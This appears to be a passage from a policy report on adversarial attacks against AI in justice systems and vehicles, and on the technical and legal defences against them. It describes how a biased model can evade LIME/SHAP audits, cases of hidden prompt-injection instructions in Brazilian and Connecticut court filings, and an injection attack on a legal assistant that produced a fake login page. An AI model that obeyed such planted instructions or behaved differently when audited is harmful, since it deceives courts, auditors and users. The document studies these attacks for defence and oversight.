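Here f is a biased model and ψ is a harmless one. A third model, trained to tell real records from altered ones, selects which of the two to use. Real defendants therefore get the biased result, while LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless model.

The researchers tested this on the records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The records included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Their biased model rated every Black defendant high risk and everyone else low risk. The harmless model used a made-up fact unrelated to race.

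With LIME, the made-up fact replaced race as the most important factor for every defendant in the test set. For one defendant, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero. The attack was less effective against SHAP, moving race out of first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the harmless model used two made-up facts. The combined model gave the same results as the biased one on all real records in the LIME version, and on 91% of them in the SHAP version.

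The experiment used COMPAS data, not the COMPAS software, so it provides no evidence that the company hides anything. The deception also has an unavoidable weakness. The model has to stay biased when it judges real defendants, so an auditor who sorted their results by race would have seen the bias immediately. A subtler bias would be harder to find this way, because some of the difference between groups might come from their criminal records.

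Using both LIME and SHAP also helps, because a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack, though a supplier who knew about the defence could look for a way around it.

### Forensic tools and the people who run them

Police and laboratories use software to compare faces, fingerprints and marks on bullets, and to locate gunshots. For difficult DNA samples, such as a mixture from several people, laboratories use probabilistic genotyping, which estimates how well different explanations fit the sample. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) reports that the developers of one such program claim 80% of certified US laboratories use it, are testing it or have bought it.

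A suspect can influence some of these tools from outside. The glasses in Sharif and colleagues' experiments could lead a face search to somebody else. A party who hands over a recording also controls its quality, which greatly affected speaker identification in RAND's tests. A suspect might mislead DNA analysis software by leaving somebody else's cigarette end at the scene, but that would mislead a human analyst just as well.

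The operator has more options. Police officers sometimes edit a photograph before they run a face search, and a laboratory analyst chooses which explanations the DNA software compares. The result is a likelihood ratio,

LR = P(evidence | prosecution's explanation) / P(evidence | alternative explanation),

which shows how many times more probable the DNA evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose the evidence has a probability of one in 1,000 if the defendant contributed to the sample, and one in a billion if a stranger did instead. The ratio is a million. If the alternative is the defendant's brother, who shares much of his DNA, the probability might be one in 100,000 and the ratio only 100. These numbers are invented, but both ratios could be correct. A jury that heard only the first would get a very misleading impression if the brother was a real suspect.

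Some public defenders told Jin and Salehi that laboratories had tested only the prosecution's explanation. This kind of error can occur without anyone tampering with the software, and inspecting the code would not reveal it.

### Hidden instructions in Brazil and Connecticut

Language models are a more direct target. Several Brazilian courts have their own systems. The labour courts use Galileu, and the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which hears appeals on federal law, uses a generative system called STJ Logos. The Supreme Court's AI platform has a security module, Maria Shield, that checks for hidden commands.

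The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of the country's courts, warned in June in its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) that the threat was no longer merely hypothetical. By then the STJ had asked for a police inquiry. Its technicians had found hidden instructions in several filings, according to Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026). A group of lawyers had also reported 11 suspicious criminal cases at the STJ, from three states and the Federal District, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026).

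The Brazilian labour case and the Connecticut case described earlier are therefore only two of many. The table shows the 2026 cases in which the court's response is known.

| Court | Filing with hidden text | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | Worker's claim | Fine of 10% of the claim; bar suspended the lawyers for 30 days |
| Labour court, São Paulo | Reply to a claim | Fine of ten minimum wages (about R$16,000) |
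| Superior Court, Connecticut | Several filings by a man without a lawyer | He must file on paper, in person |
| STJ, Sixth Panel | Criminal appeal | Report to the bar and prosecutors |
| STJ, Second Panel | Appeal by a municipality | Fine of 10% of the value of the case |
| Supreme Court | Appeal over a public job | Fine of R$3,242; report to the bar and prosecutors |
| Supreme Court | Document for a defendant in the 8 January 2023 riots | Fine of R$5,000; report to the bar and prosecutors |

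Most of the Brazilian entries come from Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026). The article also promotes a company's tool for finding hidden text, but other news reports support its account of the two Supreme Court cases.

The lawyer in the public-job appeal hid the same passage of more than 400 words twice. Macia (2026) reported in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that it argued his client's case and suggested the outcome. He admitted hiding it and said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not considered his argument. The justice in charge of the case, Cristiano Zanin, said he doesn't use AI to analyse cases, so there may have been no model for the passage to influence.

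The lawyer in the riot case denied hiding anything. He said a colleague had written the document and he had only filed it, according to Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026). The court fined him anyway. Whether or not that is what happened, lawyers do reuse templates and other people's drafts, which can contain hidden text. A strict rule gives lawyers a reason to check what they sign, but it may also punish some who didn't know the text was there.

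Hidden text in a filing can be aimed at the opposing side's AI rather than the judge's. The hidden text in Parauapebas was an instruction for an AI to contest the claim superficially and not to challenge the documents. Contesting a claim is the other side's job, so the lawyers may have hoped to weaken a reply that their opponents drafted with AI. The Connecticut judge similarly wrote that the instructions in his case were "aimed at whatever tool any reader might use", according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. He compared them to a private message to the judge, which the other side can neither see nor answer.

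Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, but National Law Review reported that the judge acknowledged using AI-assisted tools to prepare this decision. He said he had checked the work himself. A court without an official AI system can still be exposed to manipulation if a judge or clerk gives a filing to an AI tool.

### How often it happens, and whether it works

The best figure on frequency comes from the STJ. It scanned nearly six million filings, and its software flagged 116. Staff confirmed hidden instructions in 40 of these, according to Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. That is about

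40 / 6,000,000 = one filing in 150,000.

This gives a real value for p, the share of inputs that are attacked, in Raff and colleagues' formula. If a court's model is 95% accurate and a successful hidden instruction does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the court should give up at most about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy to make the model resistant. Scanning for hidden text is a much better option because it need not make the model less accurate, and in the STJ's case staff had only 116 filings to check.

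The true rate could be higher, because a scan finds only what its designers thought to look for. CNJ lists other places where an instruction could be put, including file metadata, comments, images that software converts to text, and the reference collections that some models search. An instruction could also be in visible text deep in a long attachment that nobody reads.

It is harder to establish whether any instruction has worked. The STJ's president said that STJ Logos contains specific commands that stop these tricks, and the court reported that its security layers had neutralised the attempts. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims. A convincing test would be to run each of the 40 filings through the system twice, with and without the hidden text, and compare the summaries.

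Reading the summary alone may not reveal manipulation. CNJ warns that a summary can look impartial even after a hidden instruction has distorted it. For example, it might describe four of an appellant's five arguments accurately and leave out the fifth. The summary would contain no false statements or suspicious wording, and a judge would notice the gap only by reading the appeal. CNJ adds that human review can become a formality in courts with heavy caseloads, unless the system shows which passages it relied on.

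Researchers have shown that a legal AI product can follow text hidden in a document. According to Mondaq, the security company PromptArmor tested Vincent, an assistant on the legal research platform vLex, in December 2025. The researchers disguised the hidden text as a quotation from a witness. When someone asked Vincent for the document's quotations, a fake vLex login page appeared over the chat window and would have sent anything typed there to the attacker. vLex has since fixed the flaw. This attack would steal a lawyer's password rather than change a judgment, but both kinds of attack start with a document from somebody else.

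### Forged evidence and invented cases

Courts are much more familiar with the problem of lawyers citing cases that an AI made up. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions dozens of such stories. An invented citation is visible in the filing and misleads any person who trusts it. The lawyer usually hasn't tried to deceive the court's software, and may not know that the case doesn't exist.

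A faked recording played to a jury also deceives people rather than the court's software. The two kinds of deception need different remedies. A clerk can discover an invented case by looking it up, but has to check the file itself to find hidden text.

### Why the harm can stay hidden

A manipulated risk score or DNA result may lead to a detention order or conviction that looks like any other, so the attack is harder to notice than one that causes a car crash. The defendant loses their liberty or a fair trial, and the error may come to light only on appeal, if at all. By then the defendant may have spent months in prison.

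Hidden text stays in the filing, but the defence has far less to examine when the evidence comes from forensic software. Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people in US public defence between December 2022 and August 2023, mostly lawyers who represent defendants too poor to hire their own. Several believed that police had concealed their use of face recognition. Officers can run a search and show a witness a line-up that includes the suggested person's photograph, and the court then hears about the witness without being told about the software.

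Even when lawyers know about the search, they may have no right to challenge it. Prosecutors describe it as a lead rather than evidence, and hearings on reliability cover only evidence that prosecutors plan to use at trial. The records can also be incomplete. One interviewee described a system that returned about 200 possible matches, but the police had to keep a screenshot of only the first eight. If a disguise or an edited photograph had pushed the right person down to number nine, the defence could not find out.

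Companies also refuse to show how their software works, calling it a trade secret. One interviewee had seen a confidentiality agreement that, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a flaw without the company's permission. Independent experts are scarce, and many defence offices can't afford them. These obstacles would make a manipulated tool as hard to expose as an unreliable one. The interviews cover only the defence side, though, and judges, prosecutors and software companies might describe these disputes differently.

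These obstacles add up. To expose a manipulated result, the defence has to learn that police or a laboratory used the tool, get access to it, find an expert who can spot the problem, and reach a hearing. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the chance of exposing it is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6%.

The percentages are invented, and the last step may be less likely than its percentage suggests. Several interviewees said that when they came close to a serious challenge, the prosecution or the company withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a better plea deal. Defence lawyers have a duty to take the best result for their client, so they often accept. This helps the client, but the court never examines the software, and police can keep using it against other people.

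## How well do technical defences hold?

The best image model hardened against attack still gets about a quarter of altered pictures wrong, on a test far easier than interpreting a street scene. Researchers can mathematically guarantee that a model will resist alterations, but only if the changes are much smaller than a sticker or are confined to patches of limited size. Some safeguards outside the model, such as scanning court filings for hidden text, cost little and have caught real attacks, but several others are supported mostly by reasoning rather than evidence.

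### Training a model on attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within a fixed limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

minimise over w: the average of [ the largest L(w, x + d, y) for any d with ‖d‖ ≤ e ].

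Here w stands for the weights, x for a training picture and y for its correct label. L measures how wrong the model's output is, and the average is over all the training pictures.

Nobody can calculate that largest error exactly for a big network, so the training program approximates it:

1. Take a training picture and change every pixel by a small random amount within the limit.
2. Work out, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the model's error.
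3. Move every pixel a small step in that direction, and pull back any pixel that has passed the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times in all.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture, then go on to the next one.

If the model's error is small even for the worst permitted change, no permitted change can fool it. That conclusion holds only if the search in steps 2 to 4 finds something close to the worst change. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it ended with almost the same error every time. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients would do much better, but accepted that rare, worse changes might exist.

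Searching in ten steps makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Hardened models also need more weights and more data. The paper's best model was trained on 300 million computer-generated pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, just to sort tiny pictures into ten classes.

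### What the best models achieve

That model leads RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every hardened model and records any stronger attack researchers report. In April 2026 the leaderboard listed the model at 93.68% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 73.71% under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June.

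The table adds results on harder tests, including ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet figures are averages from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), based on RobustBench's data.

| Model | Classes | Limit on each change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10 | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 10 | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
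| Best hardened model | 10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best hardened model | 100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Average of 30 hardened models | 1,000 | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

Adversarial training clearly works on the problem it addresses, since the undefended model got every attacked picture wrong. But 73.71% is a low score for a security measure. An attacker who can choose among ten pictures, and whose chances are independent, will find at least one that the model gets wrong with probability

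1 − 0.7371¹⁰ ≈ 95%.

The best hardened model's loss of ordinary accuracy depends on which model it is compared with. It scores only 1.1 points below the undefended model on the same leaderboard, but this understates the loss because the hardened model is a much larger network trained on far more pictures. Bunzel instead uses the best ordinary model on record, which scores 99.5% on the same ten classes, and the gap grows to 5.8 points. He also matched 186 hardened models, where possible, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.6 points on the ten-class test and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches were only approximate, though not those on ImageNet.

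The choice of comparison matters to anyone deciding whether to harden a model. Raff and colleagues' formula assumed that a hardened model does as well under attack as without one, which isn't true here. Let z be the loss of ordinary accuracy, r the hardened model's accuracy under attack and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every attack fools the ordinary model and all errors cost the same, hardening pays when

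p > z / (z + r).

If hardening lowers the error rate on attacked inputs by 73.7 percentage points (r = 0.737) but lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 1.1 points, it prevents as many errors as it causes when attacks make up 1.5% of inputs. If it lowers ordinary accuracy by 5.8 points, that share rises to 7.3%. Attacks on stop signs and court filings are rarer than that, so hardening makes sense there only if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

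More computation will not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of models of different sizes, found that accuracy under attack rises slowly, and projected that it would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

Part of the gap comes from a fault in the test. Three members of the group looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their model. They and GPT-4 could not reliably recognise the original object in 727 of them, some of which now seemed to show a different animal. Without those 727 pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the result suggests that an attack can stay within the usual limit on changes and still alter what a picture shows.

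### From thumbnails to a street

The pictures in the ten-class test are 32 pixels square and show one object each. A car's camera may record two million pixels per frame, about 2,000 times as many, and the software has to find the objects before it can label them. The table shows that accuracy also falls as the number of classes grows.

The permitted changes differ even more. On RobustBench the attacker may alter every pixel, but each colour value by only about 3% of its range. A sticker changes only a small part of the scene, but it can turn white into black. Training a model against small changes to every pixel doesn't train it against stickers, so 73.71% is not even a rough estimate of how well it would perform against them. Developers can train on pictures with stickers instead, but they have to guess which sizes and shapes an attacker will use.

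### A guarantee against small changes

Adversarial training doesn't rule out a better attack. Certified robustness provides a proof that no change below a stated size alters the output. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how to get such a proof for almost any image model. Their method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has the model label them all and outputs the most common label.

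Changing the picture slightly shifts the whole collection of noisy copies by the same small distance. The new collection mostly overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. Suppose the top label wins a share p of the votes and the noise has level s. Cohen and colleagues proved that after a change d the top label still wins at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖ / s)

of the votes, where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The label keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which is the case for every change smaller than

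R = s × Φ⁻¹(p).

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. A change of size 0.3 could at worst reduce the vote from 90% to 75%. The full formula also uses the runner-up's share and can give a larger radius. If the runner-up in this example gets 2% of the votes, R rises to 0.83. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

Noise makes pictures harder to recognise, so the guarantee costs accuracy. The group's results on ImageNet were:

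| Guaranteed radius | Correct and guaranteed | Correct on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later methods may do better than these 2019 figures, but they face the same conflict between more noise and a recognisable picture.

The program also has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee is highly probable, not certain. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. With s = 0.5, even full agreement guarantees a radius of only 1.23. A car that did this for 30 frames a second would have to run its model 30,000 times a second.

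### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a sticker

In this guarantee, ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which each range from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.0 covers an attacker who changes one value from 0 to 1, or 100 values by 0.1 each.

A sticker that covers 2% of a picture 224 pixels square changes about 1,000 pixels, each with three colour values. If it changes each value by half the range, the total is

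√(3,000 × 0.5²) ≈ 27,

more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. To cover such a sticker with p = 0.9, the noise level would have to be about 21 times the full range from black to white, which would leave nothing of the picture.

Defences against patches therefore assume a limit on how much of the picture the attacker controls, rather than on how far each pixel can change. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers part of the picture with a blank mask, and repeats this in enough positions that at least one mask hides the patch completely, wherever it is. If the model gives the same label every time, *PatchCleanser* accepts it. If the labels disagree, it takes each mask that led to a minority label and adds every possible second mask in turn. It accepts a minority label only if the model gives that label with every second mask, and otherwise keeps the majority label.

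This works because a mask that hides the patch leaves a clean picture, and a second mask rarely changes the label of a clean picture. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and usually expose the false label. The guarantee holds for any picture that the model labels correctly under every pair of masks, even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

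Xiang and colleagues' defence guaranteed the right answer for 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against one square patch covering 2% of the picture, and was 83.9% accurate on pictures without a patch. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on such pictures. The extra computation depends on the number of masks. With 36 masks, the model runs 36 times on a clean picture and up to about 1,300 times on one where those runs disagree.

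The defender has to estimate the largest patch an attacker will use. Xiang and colleagues also studied other shapes and two patches at once, but a patterned tracksuit or a poster over a whole stop sign covers most of the object, so any mask that hides the attack hides the object too. The 62.1% figure comes from a test set with known answers. Nobody can issue the guarantee for a new picture on the road, because that requires knowing the correct label in advance.

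### Why published defences keep failing

If a defence has not been proven to work, the evidence for it is that the attacks its designers tried did not work, and they may have tried the wrong ones. Many defences that looked strong have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

A common reason defences fail is that they disrupt the calculation of the gradient without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of 16 shades before the model sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But altered pictures that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding while calculating the direction, then putting it back to check the result.

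The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two other ways defences disrupt the gradient. Some randomly change the picture or the network so that the gradient differs each time, but an attacker can average it over many tries. Others process the picture so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes too large to use.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues tested how common the problem was by examining the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They got past seven. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found that many newer defences still failed, even though their designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026) reports similar failures in defences for language models.

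RobustBench also lists four published defences that keep less than 2% accuracy under attack, including one that keeps none. Even the leaderboard's standard attacks can be too weak. With one add-on, the leading model scored 75.28% against them, which is why Bunzel lists it as the most robust, but an attack adapted to the add-on cut the score to 73.10%, lower than the model's score without it. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

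Adversarial training has a much better record. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack on the ten-class test in 2017, and years of stronger attacks have reduced that only to 44%. Buyers should trust a modest result that many people have tried to break more than an impressive new one that only its designers have tested. AI agents may soon make such testing easier, since they could already break some published defences in early 2025.

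### Measures around the model

The table compares measures that leave the model as it is and change what surrounds it.

| Measure | Attacks it can stop | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | False signals to one sensor | More sensors, and a rule for disagreements | Mixed |
| Consistency over time | Brief or flickering false signals | Slower reactions | Some, mostly estimates |
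| Filtering text | Hidden instructions | Very little | Real cases in courts |
| Filtering images | Some small changes | Accuracy | Poor against adaptive attacks |
| Data provenance | Swapped or edited training data | Record-keeping, less usable data | Mostly reasoning |
| Backdoor screening | Simple or known triggers | Expert time, access to the model | Weak |
| Separating text from commands | Takeover by injected text | Less automation | Mostly reasoning |
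| Human review | Errors that a person can see | Staff time and delay | Depends on time and information |

**Sensor fusion** helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons, as a camera and a radar do. But Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that combining sensors can amplify an error as well as correct it. If the software has learned to give the camera more weight in daylight, for example, a fooled camera could outweigh a correct radar. RAND's analysis of the Tempe crash also showed that a majority vote fails when two of three sensors are wrong. Some carmakers have given up this protection. Tesla's driving system, for instance, deliberately uses cameras without lidar or radar.

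**Consistency over time** means that the software acts on something only after detecting it in several frames. Suppose a car acts on a sign only after detecting it in 15 frames in a row. At 30 frames a second this takes half a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels almost seven metres. If an attack produces a false sign in half of all frames, independently, the chance of 15 in a row is about one in 33,000. But a real sign that the camera detects in 95% of frames will be detected in all 15 frames of a given run only 46% of the time, so a designer would choose a looser rule, such as ten frames out of 15. The check conflicts with the sign memory in some production cars, which act on a single detection. It also doesn't stop a poster that fools the camera in every frame.

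**Input filtering** has worked better for text than for images. A program can compare the text in a file with the text visible on the page and flag any difference. Brazil's labour courts and the STJ have already caught hidden instructions by scanning filings. This check would miss an instruction in ordinary visible print. Image filters try to blur or clean away an attacker's changes, but adaptive attacks can take this into account. The textbook lists filters that rely on random changes to the picture among the defences that disrupt the gradient without fixing the weakness.

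**Data provenance** is a record of where each training example came from and who has changed it. A developer can store a short code calculated from each file, which will no longer match if anyone edits the file. This exposes an insider who alters a label or an intruder who swaps a dataset. Provenance records do not help when the picture is genuine but the scene is staged, as with launchers disguised as farm trucks. They also have little effect on models trained on billions of public web pages, unless the developer discards pages whose origin nobody can establish.

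**Backdoor screening** is the search for hidden triggers in a finished model. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possibilities, and a tester who tries 1,000 a second needs about 32 years. Testers can search more efficiently by using the model's internals, but they have to make assumptions about what the trigger looks like. Buyers could also run two models from unrelated suppliers and examine the cases where their outputs differ. A trigger planted in one is unlikely to work on the other, unless both were trained on the same corrupted data. The buyer then has to pay for two models and check many differences that have nothing to do with a trigger.

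**Keeping untrusted text separate from commands** is difficult inside a language model, so developers can instead limit what the model can do after reading the text. A court could restrict the model that reads filings to filling in fixed fields, such as names, dates and the relief requested. A hidden instruction could still produce a wrong date, but it could not open a fake login page, as the one in the vLex test did. This restriction makes the model less useful, and a free-text summary would remain open to manipulation.

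Much less research exists on protecting whole systems than on protecting models. Of the 115 papers on defences that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems such as vehicles and robots. They think a defence for these systems should work in real time, adapt to new attacks, use few resources and let people understand what it does. In most cars, smoothing with 1,000 copies of every frame would be too slow to work in real time and would use too many resources.

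### Human review under time pressure

A person can overrule a model only if there is time to check its output. There is none in the seconds before a collision, while a judge may have weeks. Between these extremes, the number of cases matters more than the time available for each. If a clerk needed two minutes to check a filing for hidden instructions, checking the STJ's nearly six million filings would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year. Checking the 116 filings that its software flagged would take less than four hours. Human review is feasible at the STJ because a filter runs first, but nobody checks the filings that the filter misses.

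Reviewers also need information that the attacker has not corrupted. An officer with three minutes to approve a target could make better use of that time if the system also showed an image from a second source, such as a thermal camera.

People and hardened models may also make some of the same mistakes. Bartoldson's colleagues looked at pictures that had fooled their hardened model, and were about 25% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the originals. The group cites earlier research in which attacks built against hardened networks fooled people more easily than attacks built against ordinary ones. The pictures were tiny, so the effect may be smaller with clear photographs. Still, a buyer who hardens the model and adds a human reviewer should not assume that the two will fail independently.

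### What a regulator could ask for, and what it could not verify

A regulator could already require a supplier to state which attacks its defence covers, and up to what size of change or patch. The supplier could also be required to report the model's accuracy under those attacks and on ordinary inputs, along with the accuracy of an unhardened model of the same design. Bunzel argues that researchers should routinely publish the unhardened model's accuracy, because buyers otherwise cannot see how much the defence reduces accuracy. An independent team with full access to the model could then attempt adaptive attacks. Courts could be required to scan filings for hidden text, and model suppliers could be required to keep records of their training data.

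Such tests can prove that a defence fails, but not that it holds. If 300 attempts with one kind of attack all fail, a regulator can be 95% confident that this attack succeeds less than about 1% of the time under the same conditions. The regulator cannot infer from this how well the defence would hold against a new kind of attack.

A regulator cannot rely on a checklist to find defences that merely disrupt the gradient. Researchers had begun to treat five warning signs as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence can show none of them and still owe its apparent strength to disrupting the gradient. No inspection can currently rule out that a large model contains a backdoor, or that an enemy staged the scenes in its training pictures.

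A certified defence is easier to check, because an inspector can verify the proof and repeat the test. But the inspector cannot confirm that attackers will stay within the limits the proof assumes. A supplier could truthfully certify a sign reader against patches covering 2% of the picture, but the guarantee would not apply to a larger sticker.

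## What existing law and standards already require

Existing law covers more of this danger than a reader would expect from the case for a separate security regime, but every sector has gaps. A European Union statute names poisoning and adversarial examples, but its duties have not yet taken effect, and it excludes military uses and most AI in cars. Carmakers in many countries must manage cyber risks before they can sell a new model, but none of the main vehicle rules requires them to test it with an altered road sign. Most people who carried out a harmful attack would already be committing a crime.

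Fatima, in *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for the US think tank R Street, relies on voluntary guidance and warns against "excessive precaution". Musser, Spring and colleagues came to a similar view in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which reports on a workshop that CSET and Stanford held in July 2022 for security experts, lawyers and officials. Most participants wanted to extend cybersecurity law to AI rather than regulate AI security separately, and they thought it too early for a comprehensive law on liability. But they also found that US cybersecurity law was a patchwork with no clear duties for the vast majority of companies, so extending it to AI would leave the same gaps.

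### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for suppliers of "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Its fifth paragraph requires, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components used in training, and inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

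The article gives no figure for what is appropriate. A regulator could find a model that got 73.71% of attacked pictures right unacceptable, even if its supplier called that the best anyone has achieved. Benchmarks and technical standards are supposed to settle such questions. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. (2024) compared the legal terms with machine-learning research. They found shortcomings in the provisions and hoped the people writing the standards would address them.

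The article also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how a system works. That phrase fits a stranger who uses a sticker to fool the system. It is a weaker fit for a lawyer who hides an instruction in a document she is entitled to file, although a court would probably treat the instruction itself as unauthorised. It doesn't fit a supplier who builds a biased model that looks fair to auditors, because the supplier is not a third party.

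The intended use determines whether any of this applies. The table draws on the list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* and on the European Commission's published examples for courts.

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist | Yes |
| Confirming that one person is who he claims to be | No |
| Judging the reliability of evidence for the police | Yes |
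| Estimating for the police whether someone will reoffend | Yes |
| Helping a judge interpret facts or apply the law | Yes |
| Searching past cases by keyword or area of law | No |
| Transcribing a hearing | Not by itself |

The second row leaves out the uses that criminals are known to have attacked most, which are identity checks like those in the frauds against ID.me and a foreign tax authority. Plate readers and software that only detects a person in a yard don't identify anyone by face or body, so they don't seem to fall under the biometrics heading either. They might still be covered if the police use them to profile people.

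Leaving out transcription is also questionable. The European Commission accepts that a transcript may become part of the evidence and that errors in it may affect people's rights, but it treats the software as a recording tool unless another AI system then processes the text. Software transcribed RAND's altered recording as the opposite of what people heard, which shows that transcription alone can reverse a recording's meaning. Checking the recording would reveal most errors of this kind, which is perhaps why the Commission is not more concerned about them.

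Article 15 does not yet apply, even to the systems it covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list includes policing and the courts, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The stated reasons for the delay include late technical standards.

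A system already in use on the starting date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, though, its supplier and users must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys a face recognition system in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before anyone has to show that it resists attack.

The Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by Verfassungsblog, which adds that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security. Because of the word "exclusively", a drone detector that an army shares with the border police should fall inside the Act, at least when the police use it.

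### Road vehicles

The EU's AI Act leaves cars to a separate body of law, under which each new type of vehicle needs official approval. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to these vehicles, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* sets out, and Article 15 is not one of them. Other articles, which took effect on 27 July 2026, require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so something like Article 15 could apply to cars later. Software that manages traffic lights as a safety component is already on the high-risk list, so it may be explicitly required to resist adversarial examples before the software in cars is.

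The main binding rule for cars is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Japan also applies it. The manufacturer must first show that it can manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. Then, for each vehicle type, it must assess the risks, protect the vehicle, test the protection and watch for attacks after sale. An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including false satellite-positioning messages. The listed threat most similar to fooling a camera is using a magnet to deceive a gearbox sensor.

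Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk". An altered stop sign could count as one, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement. It could reasonably argue that the risk is low, because 28 of 30 attacks on production cars failed in tests by Wang and colleagues. An approval authority could reply that the other two attacks worked every time.

ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, describes how engineers can assess cybersecurity risks, and carmakers commonly use it to show that they meet Regulation 155. The engineers list what an attacker might damage, trace the steps the attack would require, and rate how feasible those steps are and how bad the result would be. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access required. Anyone can reach a road sign, and putting a sticker on it takes little equipment, so a sticker attack rates as highly feasible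 on those two factors, but it rates lower on skill. The standard gives engineers a method for this assessment but does not set a threshold for passing it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is also voluntary and covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It helps engineers choose training data, find a model's weaknesses and argue that the whole vehicle is safe despite them. It addresses errors rather than attacks, but following it still gives some protection against attacks, because a car that can handle a dirty or missing sign will handle some signs that an attacker has altered.

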